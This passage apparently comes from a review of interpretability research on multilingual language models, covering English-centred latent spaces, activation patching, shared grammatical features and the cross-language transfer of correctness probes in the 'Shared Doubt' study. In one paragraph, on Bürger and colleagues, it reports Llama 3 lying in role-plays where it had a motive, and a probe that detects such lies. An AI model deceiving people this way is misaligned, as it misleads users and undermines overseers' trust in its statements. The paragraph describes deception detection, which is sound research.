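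The share of Mandarin words with an English stage was 71% in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. These figures are the least ambiguous, because some Dutch, French and German words are spelled like their English equivalents ("water" is both Dutch and English), which makes it impossible to tell which language appears in the lens output. Nouns and verbs often had an English stage, but prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya.

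The order of the models roughly follows their training, since Schut and colleagues list Gemma as trained for English alone and Aya for 23 languages. Training can't explain why Mixtral has a higher share than Llama, because both learned from plenty of French and German. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English, but size can't be the main factor either, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest share of the four. More than half of Aya's Mandarin words had no English stage that the lens could detect, so passing through an English word is evidently not necessary.

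Their second experiment changes the model's behaviour and so does not depend on what the lens can decode. They computed steering vectors for 72 words, each the difference between hidden states for sentences with the word and hidden states for a contrasting set. For "love", for example,

v = h(love) − h(hate)

While the model was writing in, say, German, they added a multiple of v to its hidden states, along with a second vector that encouraged German output. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and was coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. If the space were independent of any language, vectors from all languages should have worked about equally well.

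Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose these words in English, but the result could also come from noise in the vectors. Each vector is estimated from a few sentences, and a model that has learned English best may represent English sentences most consistently. English would then give the least noisy estimate of a direction that all the languages share. A vector averaged over several languages would help test this. It should work less well than the English vector if the space is English, but could work as well or better if the problem is noise.

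A third result from the same paper supports a shared code more directly. If the hidden state for "the capital of Canada is" consists of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, then mixing the Dutch and English versions should keep the fact intact:

α·h(Dutch) + (1 − α)·h(English) = h(Ottawa) + α·(Dutch part) + (1 − α)·(English part)

Schut and colleagues found that accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies in the two languages, so mixing did little harm. The models tended to answer the mixtures in English. Schut and colleagues take this as further evidence that the space is centred on English, but a model could tend to answer in English and still represent the fact in a language-neutral way.

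### Separating the concept from the output language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching instead of decoding hidden states. They copied a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changed. In their first experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

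| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | What the copy changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese, "lemon") | nothing |
| 12–16 | limone (Italian, "lemon") | the language |
| 17–31 | libro (Italian, "book") | the language and the concept |

At layer 12, the last token contains the output language but not yet the word to translate. The later layers therefore take "lemon" from the earlier tokens of the second prompt and output it in Italian. From about layer 17, the last token also contains the concept, so the copy overwrites both the language and the concept. Because the two enter the last token at different layers, an experimenter can change the language while keeping the concept.

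The order in which the language and the concept enter may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order, with the concept entering first. Correctness studies mostly use factual questions, so the layer numbers from word translation may not apply to them.

The first experiment leaves open whether the concept has one representation or a different one for each input language. In the second, Dumas and colleagues therefore intervened at the word to be translated instead of the last token. They took the hidden states for one concept from five prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, at a given layer and all the layers after it. If each hidden state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l, the average is

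(1/5) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/5) Σ lᵢ

and the concept survives. If the concept has a different form in each language, the average is a mixture of five codes, and the translation should get worse.

The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with a hidden state averaged across languages than with one from a single language. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. One plausible reason is that a word's translations have different second meanings, and averaging keeps the meaning they share. The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. When the researchers inserted averages into prompts that ask for a definition, the models wrote definitions about as good as those they gave for the word itself.

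These results are strong evidence against a separate code for each language, but they do not rule out English as the shared code. If the model turned "Buch", "boek" and "libro" into the same English representation before it reached the last token, the average of the five would be that English representation, and the translation would work just as well. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, many of them things one can draw. They did not test words without a close English equivalent, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which would be a harder test of whether English is an intermediate step.

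### Shared features in open models and in Claude

Grammar offers something close to that test, because many languages mark distinctions that English mostly lacks. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set:

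x = b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ + ε

Each vᵢ is a feature's fixed direction, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (usually zero), b is a constant and ε is the part the features don't capture. They also trained linear probes at the middle layer to detect each grammatical category in each of up to 23 languages, then identified the 32 features that influenced each probe most. For the same category, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender, which English shows only in a few pronouns.

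The probes depended heavily on shared features. In Llama 3, removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%. The two models had similar amounts of overlap, although more than 90% of Llama 3's training text is English and Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages. Shared grammar evidently doesn't require a balanced mix of training languages.

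Brinkmann and colleagues also set a single feature to a high value while Llama 3 was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the grammar of the translation as intended, for example from present to past tense, and rarely affected other grammatical categories. But the values usually had to be far outside the normal range, and sometimes the output turned into nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. They conclude that the models' common language may be concepts, but concede that these probably lean towards the way English handles them.

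*The Same but Different*, a study of English and Chinese models, also reports evidence that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes the two languages share. A circuit here is a chain of internal components that together perform a task.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to Anthropic, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active in each language and activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The shared part of the circuitry was larger in bigger models.

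This goes further than finding similar hidden states because it traces a short computation from question to answer and finds that the languages share its central steps. However, the task is very simple. Anthropic claims only that Claude "sometimes" works in a conceptual space shared between languages, and says that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

### Arithmetic reasoning in eleven languages

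By 2026, researchers had extended the question to reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, examined whether such models reach the answer internally before they write it down. They used versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. They cut off the written reasoning at various points and made the model answer at once. Their score is

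LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

where a(r) is the share of problems the model solves after seeing the first fraction r of its reasoning. Among the problems it solves, g(r) is the share for which the correct answer already appears in the visible text. A high score means many correct answers before the model has written them.

In the largest model, the score was .53 for English, .51 for French and .30 for both Swahili and Telugu. Liu and colleagues conclude that internal reasoning is weaker in languages with little training text. But the score also falls when the model solves fewer problems. Averaged over all cut-off points, it solved 75% of problems in English and 38% in Swahili. Dividing the score by this average gives the proportion of correct answers that came before the answer appeared in the text, about 71% for English and 79% for Swahili. So although the model solves fewer problems in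 Swahili, its correct answers depend no more on having written the answer first than they do in English. On competition problems, the score was at most .06 in every language.

Next, they used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer's first token at every layer. The curves were very similar in shape across all 11 languages. Because the answers are numerals, which are the same in every language here, the English bias of the vocabulary is less of a problem than it was for "flower" and 花. For the same reason, the curves can show that the answer emerges at similar depths, but they can't show which language it emerges in.

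As evidence for English, Liu and colleagues compared each language's hidden states with those of English at the same cut-off points. German and other languages with a lot of training text were more similar to English than Swahili and Telugu were. In German, the similarity was nearly as high for problems the model got wrong as for those it got right, while in Thai it was higher for problems the model got right. They interpret these results as showing an English-centred route that well-resourced languages follow closely and Thai follows mainly when the reasoning succeeds.

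The measure can't establish that English is the centre. It is plain cosine similarity, which Kargaran and colleagues showed can be high even between unrelated sentences. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used German's average similarity to the other languages, which Swahili and Telugu lower. German might be just as close to French as to English. Comparing individual pairs of well-resourced languages would show whether English is the centre or just one of several languages that the model represents well.

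English-like reasoning also isn't always better. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) examined the written reasoning of four models in ten languages. Most of the features it measured were associated with correct answers, but the association varied in strength by language and sometimes reversed. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (September 2026) still described internal representations as often English-centric, but also cited evidence for a mixture of shared and language-specific activity.

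### What a correctness probe needs

The evidence fits a space that languages share but that is biased towards whichever language dominated the training text. For a correctness probe, this bias matters less than whether the languages share representations. A probe trained on French can work in Japanese whether the shared representations are English-like or neutral. Only separate representations for each language would rule out transfer.

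If the shared space's lean adds the same vector to the hidden states of every language, a probe trained on French compensates through its constant b. It then works equally well in Japanese whether the vector points towards English, Chinese or no particular language. If French hidden states lie closer to English than Telugu ones do, the difference becomes part of the gap between the two language means, which harms the probe's calibration but not its ranking. Ranking gets worse if French and Telugu represent correctness along different directions.

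None of the experiments on this dispute tested for a correctness signal. They examined the meanings of words, grammatical categories and the answers to sums. Their results may not extend to correctness, because Riemenschneider and Frank's experiments with artificial languages showed that a probe for one property can transfer while a probe for another fails. The logit lens is also unlikely to find a correctness signal. When a model is about to write "Ottawa" in an answer about Canada, any representation of its chance of being right may lie in directions that don't affect the next word.

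## Can a probe trained in one language recognise correct answers in another?

Kyriakou and colleagues looked directly for a shared correctness signal. They trained a linear probe to predict whether two models had answered French questions correctly, then applied it unchanged to answers in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. In most cases the probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones nearly as well as a probe trained on the test language itself. Its confidence scores transferred much less well, and a simpler estimate that needs no training often ranked the answers better than the probe did.

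### Questions, models and labels

The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before answering, but the researchers turned this off. They wrote each prompt in the language of its question and asked for an answer of at most ten words or for just a date or number.

The questions came from two datasets that exist in parallel translations. MKQA has 10,000 questions in 26 languages, originally real queries in English. Kyriakou and colleagues dropped yes/no questions, questions without a reference answer, and questions whose answer changes over time, such as the population of India, which left 5,237. Global-MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects in 42 languages. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated how well each question could be answered without its options, and the researchers kept the 4,215 that scored at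 least 8 out of 10.

French was the main source language. Spanish is closely related to French, while English is less closely related but dominates the training text of most models. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct or wrong. For Global-MMLU in languages other than French, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did this because it cost less. The table gives the share of answers marked correct.

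| | English | French | Spanish | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MKQA | .26 | .18 | .18 | .16 | .13 | .12 |
| Llama 3.1, MKQA | .38 | .27 | .24 | .26 | .17 | .14 |
| Qwen3, Global-MMLU | .40 | .27 | .26 | .23 | .22 | .22 |
| Llama 3.1, Global-MMLU | .35 | .24 | .24 | .19 | .19 | .17 |

To check the GPT judges, two native speakers of each language marked the same 50 questions. The judges agreed with the speakers on 90.3% of the 279 answers on which both speakers gave the same verdict. Agreement was weaker in Japanese, where the judges rejected about five of the 13 correct answers and accepted one incorrect answer. If that rate held for the whole dataset, the models would be noticeably better in Japanese than the table shows, though 13 answers are too few to estimate by how much.

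### The probe's formula

Most probes read one layer. This one reads a weighted average of all of them, with weights that it learns. Let h₁, …, h_L be the hidden states of one token after each of the model's L layers. The probe has one number wₗ per layer, and a softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

αₗ = exp(wₗ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)

h̄ = Σₗ αₗ hₗ

confidence = σ(v·h̄ + b)

The last line is the ordinary linear probe, applied to the pooled state h̄ instead of a single layer's hidden state. For Llama, the probe has 4,129 parameters, made up of 32 layer weights, 4,096 entries in v and the constant b. Averaging across layers makes sense only if each entry of the hidden state means roughly the same thing at every layer. Kyriakou and colleagues assume it does, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Training gave most weight to the middle layers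 when the probe read the last answer token.

Two details of the training matter for calibration. Hidden states grow in size from layer to layer, so the researchers rescaled every entry to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They computed the means and standard deviations on the French training data and applied the same values to all the other languages. A constant difference between French and Japanese hidden states therefore stays in the data. They also made correct answers, which were rare, count for more in the loss that training minimises:

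loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ w₊ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖v‖²

Here yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, pᵢ is the probe's confidence, and λ‖v‖² keeps the entries of v small. The weight w₊ depends on the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the training data.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the French questions, used 15% to choose its settings and kept 15% for testing. Because the datasets contain the same questions in every language, a French training question could appear in Japanese as a test question. The researchers say their splits prevent leakage, but they describe only how they kept the share of correct answers equal across the splits, which would not by itself keep translations of training questions out of the test set.

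### Transfer from French

The table gives the AUROC of the French-trained probe at the last answer token. The number in brackets is the difference from the AUROC of the oracle probe, which was trained on the test language.

| Test language | Qwen3, MKQA | Qwen3, Global-MMLU | Llama 3.1, MKQA | Llama 3.1, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (source) | .82 | .78 | .82 | .76 |
| Spanish | .82 (−.01) | .74 (−.03) | .77 (−.04) | .78 (.00) |
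| English | .70 (−.08) | .72 (−.04) | .76 (−.02) | .75 (−.02) |
| Polish | .73 (−.09) | .75 (−.04) | .74 (−.05) | .77 (+.01) |
| Russian | .80 (+.01) | .72 (−.08) | .78 (−.05) | .73 (−.06) |
| Japanese | .64 (−.23) | .72 (−.07) | .77 (−.03) | .72 (−.01) |

In 19 of the 20 combinations with a new language, the AUROC is at least .70 and at most .09 below the oracle probe's. If the models stored correctness along an unrelated direction for each language, the AUROC in these combinations would be close to .5. The exception is Qwen3's Japanese answers on MKQA, where an oracle probe reaches .87 and the French probe only .64.

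The judge's errors in Japanese can't explain this exception. Wrong labels would also hurt the oracle probe, which does better in Japanese than in any other language. The hidden states contain a signal that matches the labels, but the French probe misses most of it.

AUROC differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to sampling variation. Each test set has fewer than 800 questions, and Qwen3 answered only about 90 of the Japanese MKQA questions correctly.

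The researchers also trained probes on the last query token, before the model has written anything. On MKQA, Qwen3's French probe had an AUROC of .73 in French, .72 in Russian, .71 in Spanish, .70 in English, .67 in Polish and .57 in Japanese. These scores are mostly lower than those at the last answer token, as expected, because the probe has no information about the answer the model will go on to give. It can only use the question and the model's state after reading it, so an obvious alternative explanation for its scores is that it detects how easy the question is.

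On English, the AUROC of an English-trained probe rises from .70 before the answer to .78 after it, while that of a French-trained probe stays at .70. Training on French therefore works as well as training on English before the answer, but provides none of the improvement that comes from the answer. English is unusual here, since the French-trained probe's AUROC does rise on Russian, by .08.

### Linguistic distance

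Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that discrimination broadly declines with linguistic distance from the source language, but Qwen3's results on MKQA fit this pattern poorly. The French probe slightly outperforms the Russian oracle, even though Russian belongs to a different branch of Indo-European and uses a different alphabet. The same probe falls .08 short of the English oracle, despite the alphabet and large vocabulary that English and French share. On Polish, which is a Slavic language like Russian, the gap is .09.

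In the other three columns, the gap is larger for Russian than for English, as expected if the claim is true. The appendix reports the same experiments with English as the source. Averaging over both models and both datasets makes the results clearer, so the table shows how far the transferred probe falls below the oracle on average.

| Source | French | Spanish | English | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
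|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | – | .02 | .04 | .04 | .05 | .09 |
| English | .03 | .04 | – | .06 | .07 | .08 |

The order roughly follows linguistic distance, especially for transfer from English. For transfer from French, most of the trend depends on two languages, Spanish and Japanese. Spanish is easier than the rest, and Japanese is harder only because of the one bad result on MKQA. Without it, the average gap for Japanese would be .04, the same as for English and Polish.

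That bad result also depends on the source language. A probe trained on Qwen3's English answers reaches .78 on the same Japanese questions, against .64 for the French probe. An English-centred space would suggest this order, but in Llama it reverses, with the French probe reaching .77 on Japanese MKQA questions and the English probe .64. Which source language works for a distant target seems to depend on the model, so no measure of the distance between languages could capture it.

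Distance between languages also can't explain why transfer differs by direction, since the distance is the same both ways. When the researchers repeated the experiment for all pairs of source and target languages, poor transfer into the most distant language did not always mean poor transfer out of it. A probe may pick up cues that exist only in its source language, and some languages may have more of these cues than others.

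With six languages, the effect of linguistic distance is also hard to separate from that of the amount of training text. When the probe is trained on English, the gaps grow in the order French, Spanish, Polish, Russian, Japanese, and the models' accuracy falls in nearly the same order. Transfer to Russian and Japanese might be harder because they are unlike English, or because the models represent correctness less consistently in languages they have learned less well. Testing a distant language with plenty of training text, or a close relative of French with very little, would help distinguish these explanations.

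### Why calibration follows a different pattern

Kyriakou and colleagues report that, across all source–target pairs, calibration was better when the model's accuracy was similar in the two languages, and did not follow linguistic distance. They attribute the effect of accuracy to a shift in the prior, which is the overall share of correct answers.

Bayes' rule shows how this works. For a hidden state h,

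P(correct | h) / P(wrong | h) = [ p(h | correct) / p(h | wrong) ] × [ P(correct) / P(wrong) ]

The first factor on the right measures how much more typical h is of correct answers than of wrong ones. Suppose it is the same in every language and equals 5 for some answer. On MKQA, Qwen3 gets 18% of French questions right, so the odds that the answer is correct are 5 × .18/.82, or 1.1, a probability of 52%. For the same hidden state, the probability should be 41% in Japanese, where Qwen3 gets 12% right, and 64% in English, where it gets 26% right. A probe trained on French gives 52% in all three languages, so it is overconfident in Japanese and underconfident in English. The ranking of answers within each language stays the same because the odds of every answer change by the same factor.

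The results for Llama's probe trained on English MKQA answers largely fit this account. Its ECE is .13 in English, .23 in French and .68 in Japanese, while the model's accuracy falls from .38 to .27 to .14. The results for the French probe do not fit. Its ECE is .54 in Spanish, where Llama's accuracy is .24, close to the .27 in French, but only .11 in Russian, where accuracy is .17. Across the 20 combinations with French as the source, the correlation between the size of the accuracy difference and the ECE at the last answer token is only about .08.

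One reason may be the extra weight on correct answers. If w₊ equals the ratio of wrong to correct answers, it cancels the second factor in Bayes' rule, and the probe behaves as though half of all answers were correct. The French answer from the example then gets a confidence of 83% instead of 52%, so the probe is overconfident even in French. Its error in a new language depends more on how far that language's accuracy is below one half than on how far it is from the French accuracy.

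The prior alone can't explain the worst cases, because it could not raise the probe's average confidence in any language above 50%. Llama gets 24% of the Spanish questions right, so the prior accounts for an ECE of at most .26, less than half of the .54 measured. The rest could come from the difference between the language means, which would push all Spanish scores up together. The AUROC of .77 in Spanish fits this explanation.

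The damage is large enough to make the raw confidences nearly useless in places. Anyone who gave all of Qwen3's answers a confidence of 18%, the model's accuracy in French, would get a Brier score of

a(1 − a) + (a − .18)²

in a language with accuracy a. For Japanese this is .109, while the probe at the last answer token scores .16, and lower is better. A constant confidence equal to the French accuracy beats the probe in all five new languages on both datasets for Qwen3, and in about half of the cases for Llama.

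The researchers suggest correcting the confidences afterwards, for example by temperature scaling, which divides v·h̄ + b by a constant before applying the sigmoid. This would help with confidences that are too extreme, but it cannot remove a constant shift in the scores, because a score of 0 stays at 0 and still gives a confidence of 50%. Adjusting b as well could remove the shift. Estimating one or two numbers for a new language takes far fewer labelled answers than training a new probe, though the method would no longer be strictly zero-shot.

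### Comparison with other estimates of confidence

Four other estimates provide a standard for the probe:

- Sequence likelihood is the probability the model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length.
- P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues, shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of "true".
- Verbalised confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model states when asked, in the language of the question.
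- The mass-mean probe, from Marks and Tegmark, uses the difference between the average hidden states of correct and wrong answers as its direction. Here it learned from French answers at a middle layer.

The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 on MKQA, measured after the answer is complete. Only the mass-mean probe has to transfer between languages, because the first three methods use no labelled examples in any language.

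| | French | English | Spanish | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | .82 | .70 | .82 | .73 | .80 | .64 |
| Sequence likelihood | .80 | .80 | .81 | .82 | .79 | .81 |
| Mass-mean probe | .67 | .67 | .65 | .71 | .73 | .83 |
| Verbalised confidence | .71 | .70 | .75 | .67 | .72 | .67 |
| P(True) | .63 | .69 | .30 | .61 | .43 | .60 |

Kyriakou and colleagues say that their probe outperforms several kinds of baseline, but sequence likelihood is usually better at ranking answers. Averaged over the five new languages, sequence likelihood scores .81 here and the probe scores .74. Sequence likelihood also leads on Global-MMLU, by .74 to .73 for Qwen3 and .79 to .75 for Llama. It trails only for Llama on MKQA, by .74 to .76. Someone who wants to pick out a model's least reliable Polish or Japanese answers therefore gains little from a French probe if the model's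 own token probabilities are available.

Sequence likelihood is much worse calibrated than the probe. Its ECE for Qwen3 on MKQA is between .54 and .62, compared with .12 to .24 for the probe, because the model gives high probabilities to many wrong answers. But this comparison favours the probe, which learned the share of correct answers from thousands of labelled French examples, while sequence likelihood was not fitted to any labels. A simple rescaling fitted on the same French examples would leave sequence likelihood's ranking unchanged and should bring its confidences closer to the real share of correct answers.

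In each language, P(True)'s ECE and Brier score are almost identical, and both match the share of correct answers, as they would if it gave every answer a confidence of 0. Its low ECE in Russian (.12) is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. In Spanish, P(True) tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

The most surprising figure is the mass-mean probe's .83 in Japanese, which beats both the same probe's .67 in French and the trained probe's .64. The French answers evidently contain a direction that works for Japanese, but training on them led to a different one. The trained probe is a form of logistic regression, so its direction may have tilted away from an overlapping feature, as Marks and Tegmark suggested for truth. The mass-mean probe does not reliably fix this, since for Japanese it scores only .52 on Global-MMLU and .62 for Llama on MKQA.

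The strength of sequence likelihood also raises the possibility that the probe mainly detects token probabilities. By the last answer token, the model has generated the whole answer, and its hidden state may encode how probable each token was. If the probe relies mainly on this information, its transfer between languages would be real but less interesting, because high token probabilities go with correct answers in all six languages. One could test this by checking whether the probe still separates correct from wrong answers with the same likelihood.

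### An earlier test with true and false statements in German

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained probes on English statements and tested them on German ones. Their main aim was to explain the known failure of truth probes on statements containing "not".

They approximated the hidden state of a statement's last token as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the mean for statements of that kind, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The other vector, t_P, points towards the true statements among affirmative ones, but towards the false statements among negated ones. For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is therefore 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained only on these learns roughly the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements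 the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). Along the probe's direction it comes to

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If the two vectors are about equally long, this is close to zero and the probe cannot separate true from false. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate t_G.

Another language could cause the same trouble as negation by adding its own truth direction. Bürger and colleagues tested this with 600 statements, made up of 50 on each of six topics and their negations. They machine-translated these into German, and a native speaker among them checked the translations. After they added the German statements, two directions still captured most of the truth-related variation in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Their classifier, trained only on English, was a few percentage points less accurate on the German statements than on the English ones. Its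 accuracy on English topics it had not seen was 94%.

German is an easy test, since it is closely related to English and many of the statements consist largely of names. The experiment also concerns truth rather than correctness, and most of the statements are simple enough that the model can probably judge them. In MKQA, Qwen3 gets more than four out of five French questions wrong. When it writes a wrong answer, it often has no better one to compare it with, so a direction that marks known falsehoods might not mark these answers. Bürger and colleagues also applied their classifier to statements that Llama 3 generated in role-plays, some of which gave it a reason to lie. The classifier separated clear lies from honest replies with 94% accuracy. But the role-plays supplied the relevant facts, for instance that a house had termites, so the model had the correct information when it lied.

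They also found a split between ranking and calibration within English. True and false statements about cities separated perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of 1, yet the classifier got about 200 of the 1,496 wrong. All the errors were false statements that it called true, because the cut-off it had learned from other topics was in the wrong place. After comparing their method with logistic regression, they concluded that a direction generalises better when it is learned separately from the constant b, but that a constant that generalises is then harder to find. The mass-mean probe in *Shared Doubt* also sets its direction without fitting a constant at the same time, and in Japanese on MKQA it ranked well but had an ECE of .23.

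### What was new in 2026

Transfer between languages was not new in itself. *Truth from uncertainty*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes uncertainty heads, detectors that flag false claims in a language model's output. The heads outperformed other systems by 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian, although their training data included none of these languages. These figures do not measure how much worse a head does in German for not being trained on it, which would require a comparison with an oracle probe trained on German.

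Kyriakou and colleagues claim to be the first to transfer confidence estimates to new languages by probing a model's hidden states in open-ended question answering. All of these qualifiers are necessary because Bürger and colleagues had already transferred a linear probe from English to German, though theirs classified the truth of statements, most of which were given to the model rather than generated by it. *Shared Doubt* tests probes on the model's own answers, including many errors that the model lacked the information to detect, and compares the transferred probes with oracle probes in five new languages.

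The study covers a narrow range of models, answers and languages. Both models have 8 billion parameters, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect the results to hold for larger models but have not tested any. The answers are a few words long, so the probe has an obvious last token to read. A long answer may mix right and wrong claims, and a single score at the end could not distinguish them. Five of the six languages are European, and all six have plenty of text on the web. The researchers expect worse transfer to languages that are less related to the source language or rarer in the training text. Those languages also have the fewest labelled answers, so a probe trained on another language would be most useful there.

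## In which layers does the transferable signal lie?

Kyriakou and colleagues gave their probe an average of all layers, so its transfer scores don't show which layers hold the correctness signal. When they examined the probe itself, the middle layers mattered most. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, got better-calibrated confidence from layers in the last quarter of the model. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, found that probes for difficulty transfer best from "shallow" layers. But the studies measured different things, and a "shallow" layer in Llama 3.1 8B is about layer 16 of 32, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

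### Layer weights in the correctness probe

The probe in *Shared Doubt* began training with equal layer weights, 1/32 for Llama and 1/36 for Qwen3. The loss penalized large values only in the direction v, so it did not penalize the layer weights for moving away from equal. Training lowered the weights of the early layers and raised those of the middle layers when the probe read the last answer token, for both datasets. The weights stayed closer to equal when it read the last query token.

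These weights are comparable because Kyriakou and colleagues standardised each layer's hidden states before averaging them. Otherwise the last layers would dominate even with equal weights, since the variance of the hidden states grows exponentially with depth in models like Llama. The standardisation uses the source language's scale, so in a target language a layer can count for somewhat more or less than its weight. A layer's contribution to the score is αₗ v·hₗ, so even a layer with a high weight contributes little if its hidden states hardly vary along v.

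The researchers trained probes on each of the six languages and compared the probes' weights by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation). The correlation averaged .69 over the 15 pairs of source languages. It was highest for Qwen3 on Global-MMLU (.79) and lowest for Qwen3 on MKQA (.61), where one language pair had a correlation of only .25. So largely the same layers matter whichever language a probe is trained on.

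The weights also varied less between source languages than between training runs with different random seeds. The standard deviation across languages was .49 to .84 times the standard deviation across seeds. This comparison may understate the differences between languages, because if each language's weights are an average over ten seeds, chance alone would produce a ratio of about .32 (1/√10).

### Removing layers from the probe

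A high weight does not prove that the probe needs a layer, because neighbouring layers contain much the same information. Kyriakou and colleagues therefore removed layers and measured the loss:

Δ(l) = P(full probe) − P(probe without layer l)

Here P is a measure of performance such as AUROC. They removed three neighbouring layers at a time, in two ways. Both start from the probe's score for answer i before the sigmoid, written as a sum over layers:

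z(i) = Σ αₗ sₗ(i) + b, where sₗ(i) = v·hₗ(i)

Weight ablation sets the weights of the three layers to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. Representation ablation keeps all the weights but replaces the three layers' values with those of other answers in the test set:

z′(i) = Σ₍l∉W₎ αₗ sₗ(i) + Σ₍l∈W₎ αₗ sₗ(jₗ) + b

W is the set of removed layers, and jₗ is an answer drawn at random for layer l. The swap leaves the overall spread of values at that layer unchanged and breaks only their link with the answer.

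Suppose a model had three layers with weights .2, .5 and .3, and for some answer the values of s were 1, 2 and −1. With b = 0, the score is .9, a confidence of 71%. If we remove the second layer by weight ablation, the other weights are rescaled to .4 and .6, the score falls to −.2 and the confidence to 45%. If we instead replace the second layer's value with −1, taken from another answer, the score is −.6 and the confidence 35%.

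Removing the middle layers made the probe worse. Calibration suffered more in new languages than in French, while the damage to discrimination was similar. Removing late layers sometimes improved the probe in new languages, and Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that it had learned something specific to its source language from those layers. Removing layers with higher weights generally caused a larger loss in both the source language and new languages, though less consistently for calibration.

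Kyriakou and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the weights causally affect performance, meaning the probe's performance. They remove a layer after the model has written its answer, so the removal changes neither the answer nor the model's hidden states. The ablations therefore show which layers the probe relies on, but not whether the model uses the signal.

### Equal weights work about as well

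A second version of the probe had fixed, equal weights and learned only v and b. It did about as well as the first, better in some comparisons and worse in others. This seems to contradict the idea that the signal is in the middle, but the residual stream offers an explanation. Each layer adds an update gₗ to the running sum, so that

hₗ = h₀ + g₁ + … + gₗ

and the plain average over L layers is

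(1/L) Σ hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ ((L − k + 1)/L) gₖ

Each layer's update carries through to all the layers above it, so in a plain average over 32 layers, layer 1's update has a weight of 1, layer 16's has 17/32 (.53) and layer 32's has 1/32 (.03). The average therefore already contains the middle layers' information and mostly leaves out what the last layers add. Standardisation changes these weights because it divides each layer's hidden states by a different amount, but updates still carry through in the same way.

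Kyriakou and colleagues repeated both ablations on the equal-weight probe. The layers whose removal hurt its discrimination were nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of at least .92 between the two probes in all eight combinations they compared. They conclude that the importance of the middle layers is a property of the representations. Their result rules out the learned weights as the cause, but v could still be responsible. Both probes fit v to an average of all layers. If neighbouring layers are alike, the middle ones probably resemble that average most, and v might suit them best for this reason alone. Training a separate probe on every layer would avoid the problem.

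### Confidence read from the output vocabulary

Zhou and colleagues gave models from eight families multiple-choice questions in many languages. They used the probability of the chosen option's letter as the model's confidence, without training a probe. To get a confidence cₗ from an earlier layer l, they applied the logit lens there and looked up the probability of the letter the model chose at its final layer. Because the answer is always the final layer's, accuracy is the same at every layer and only the confidence changes.

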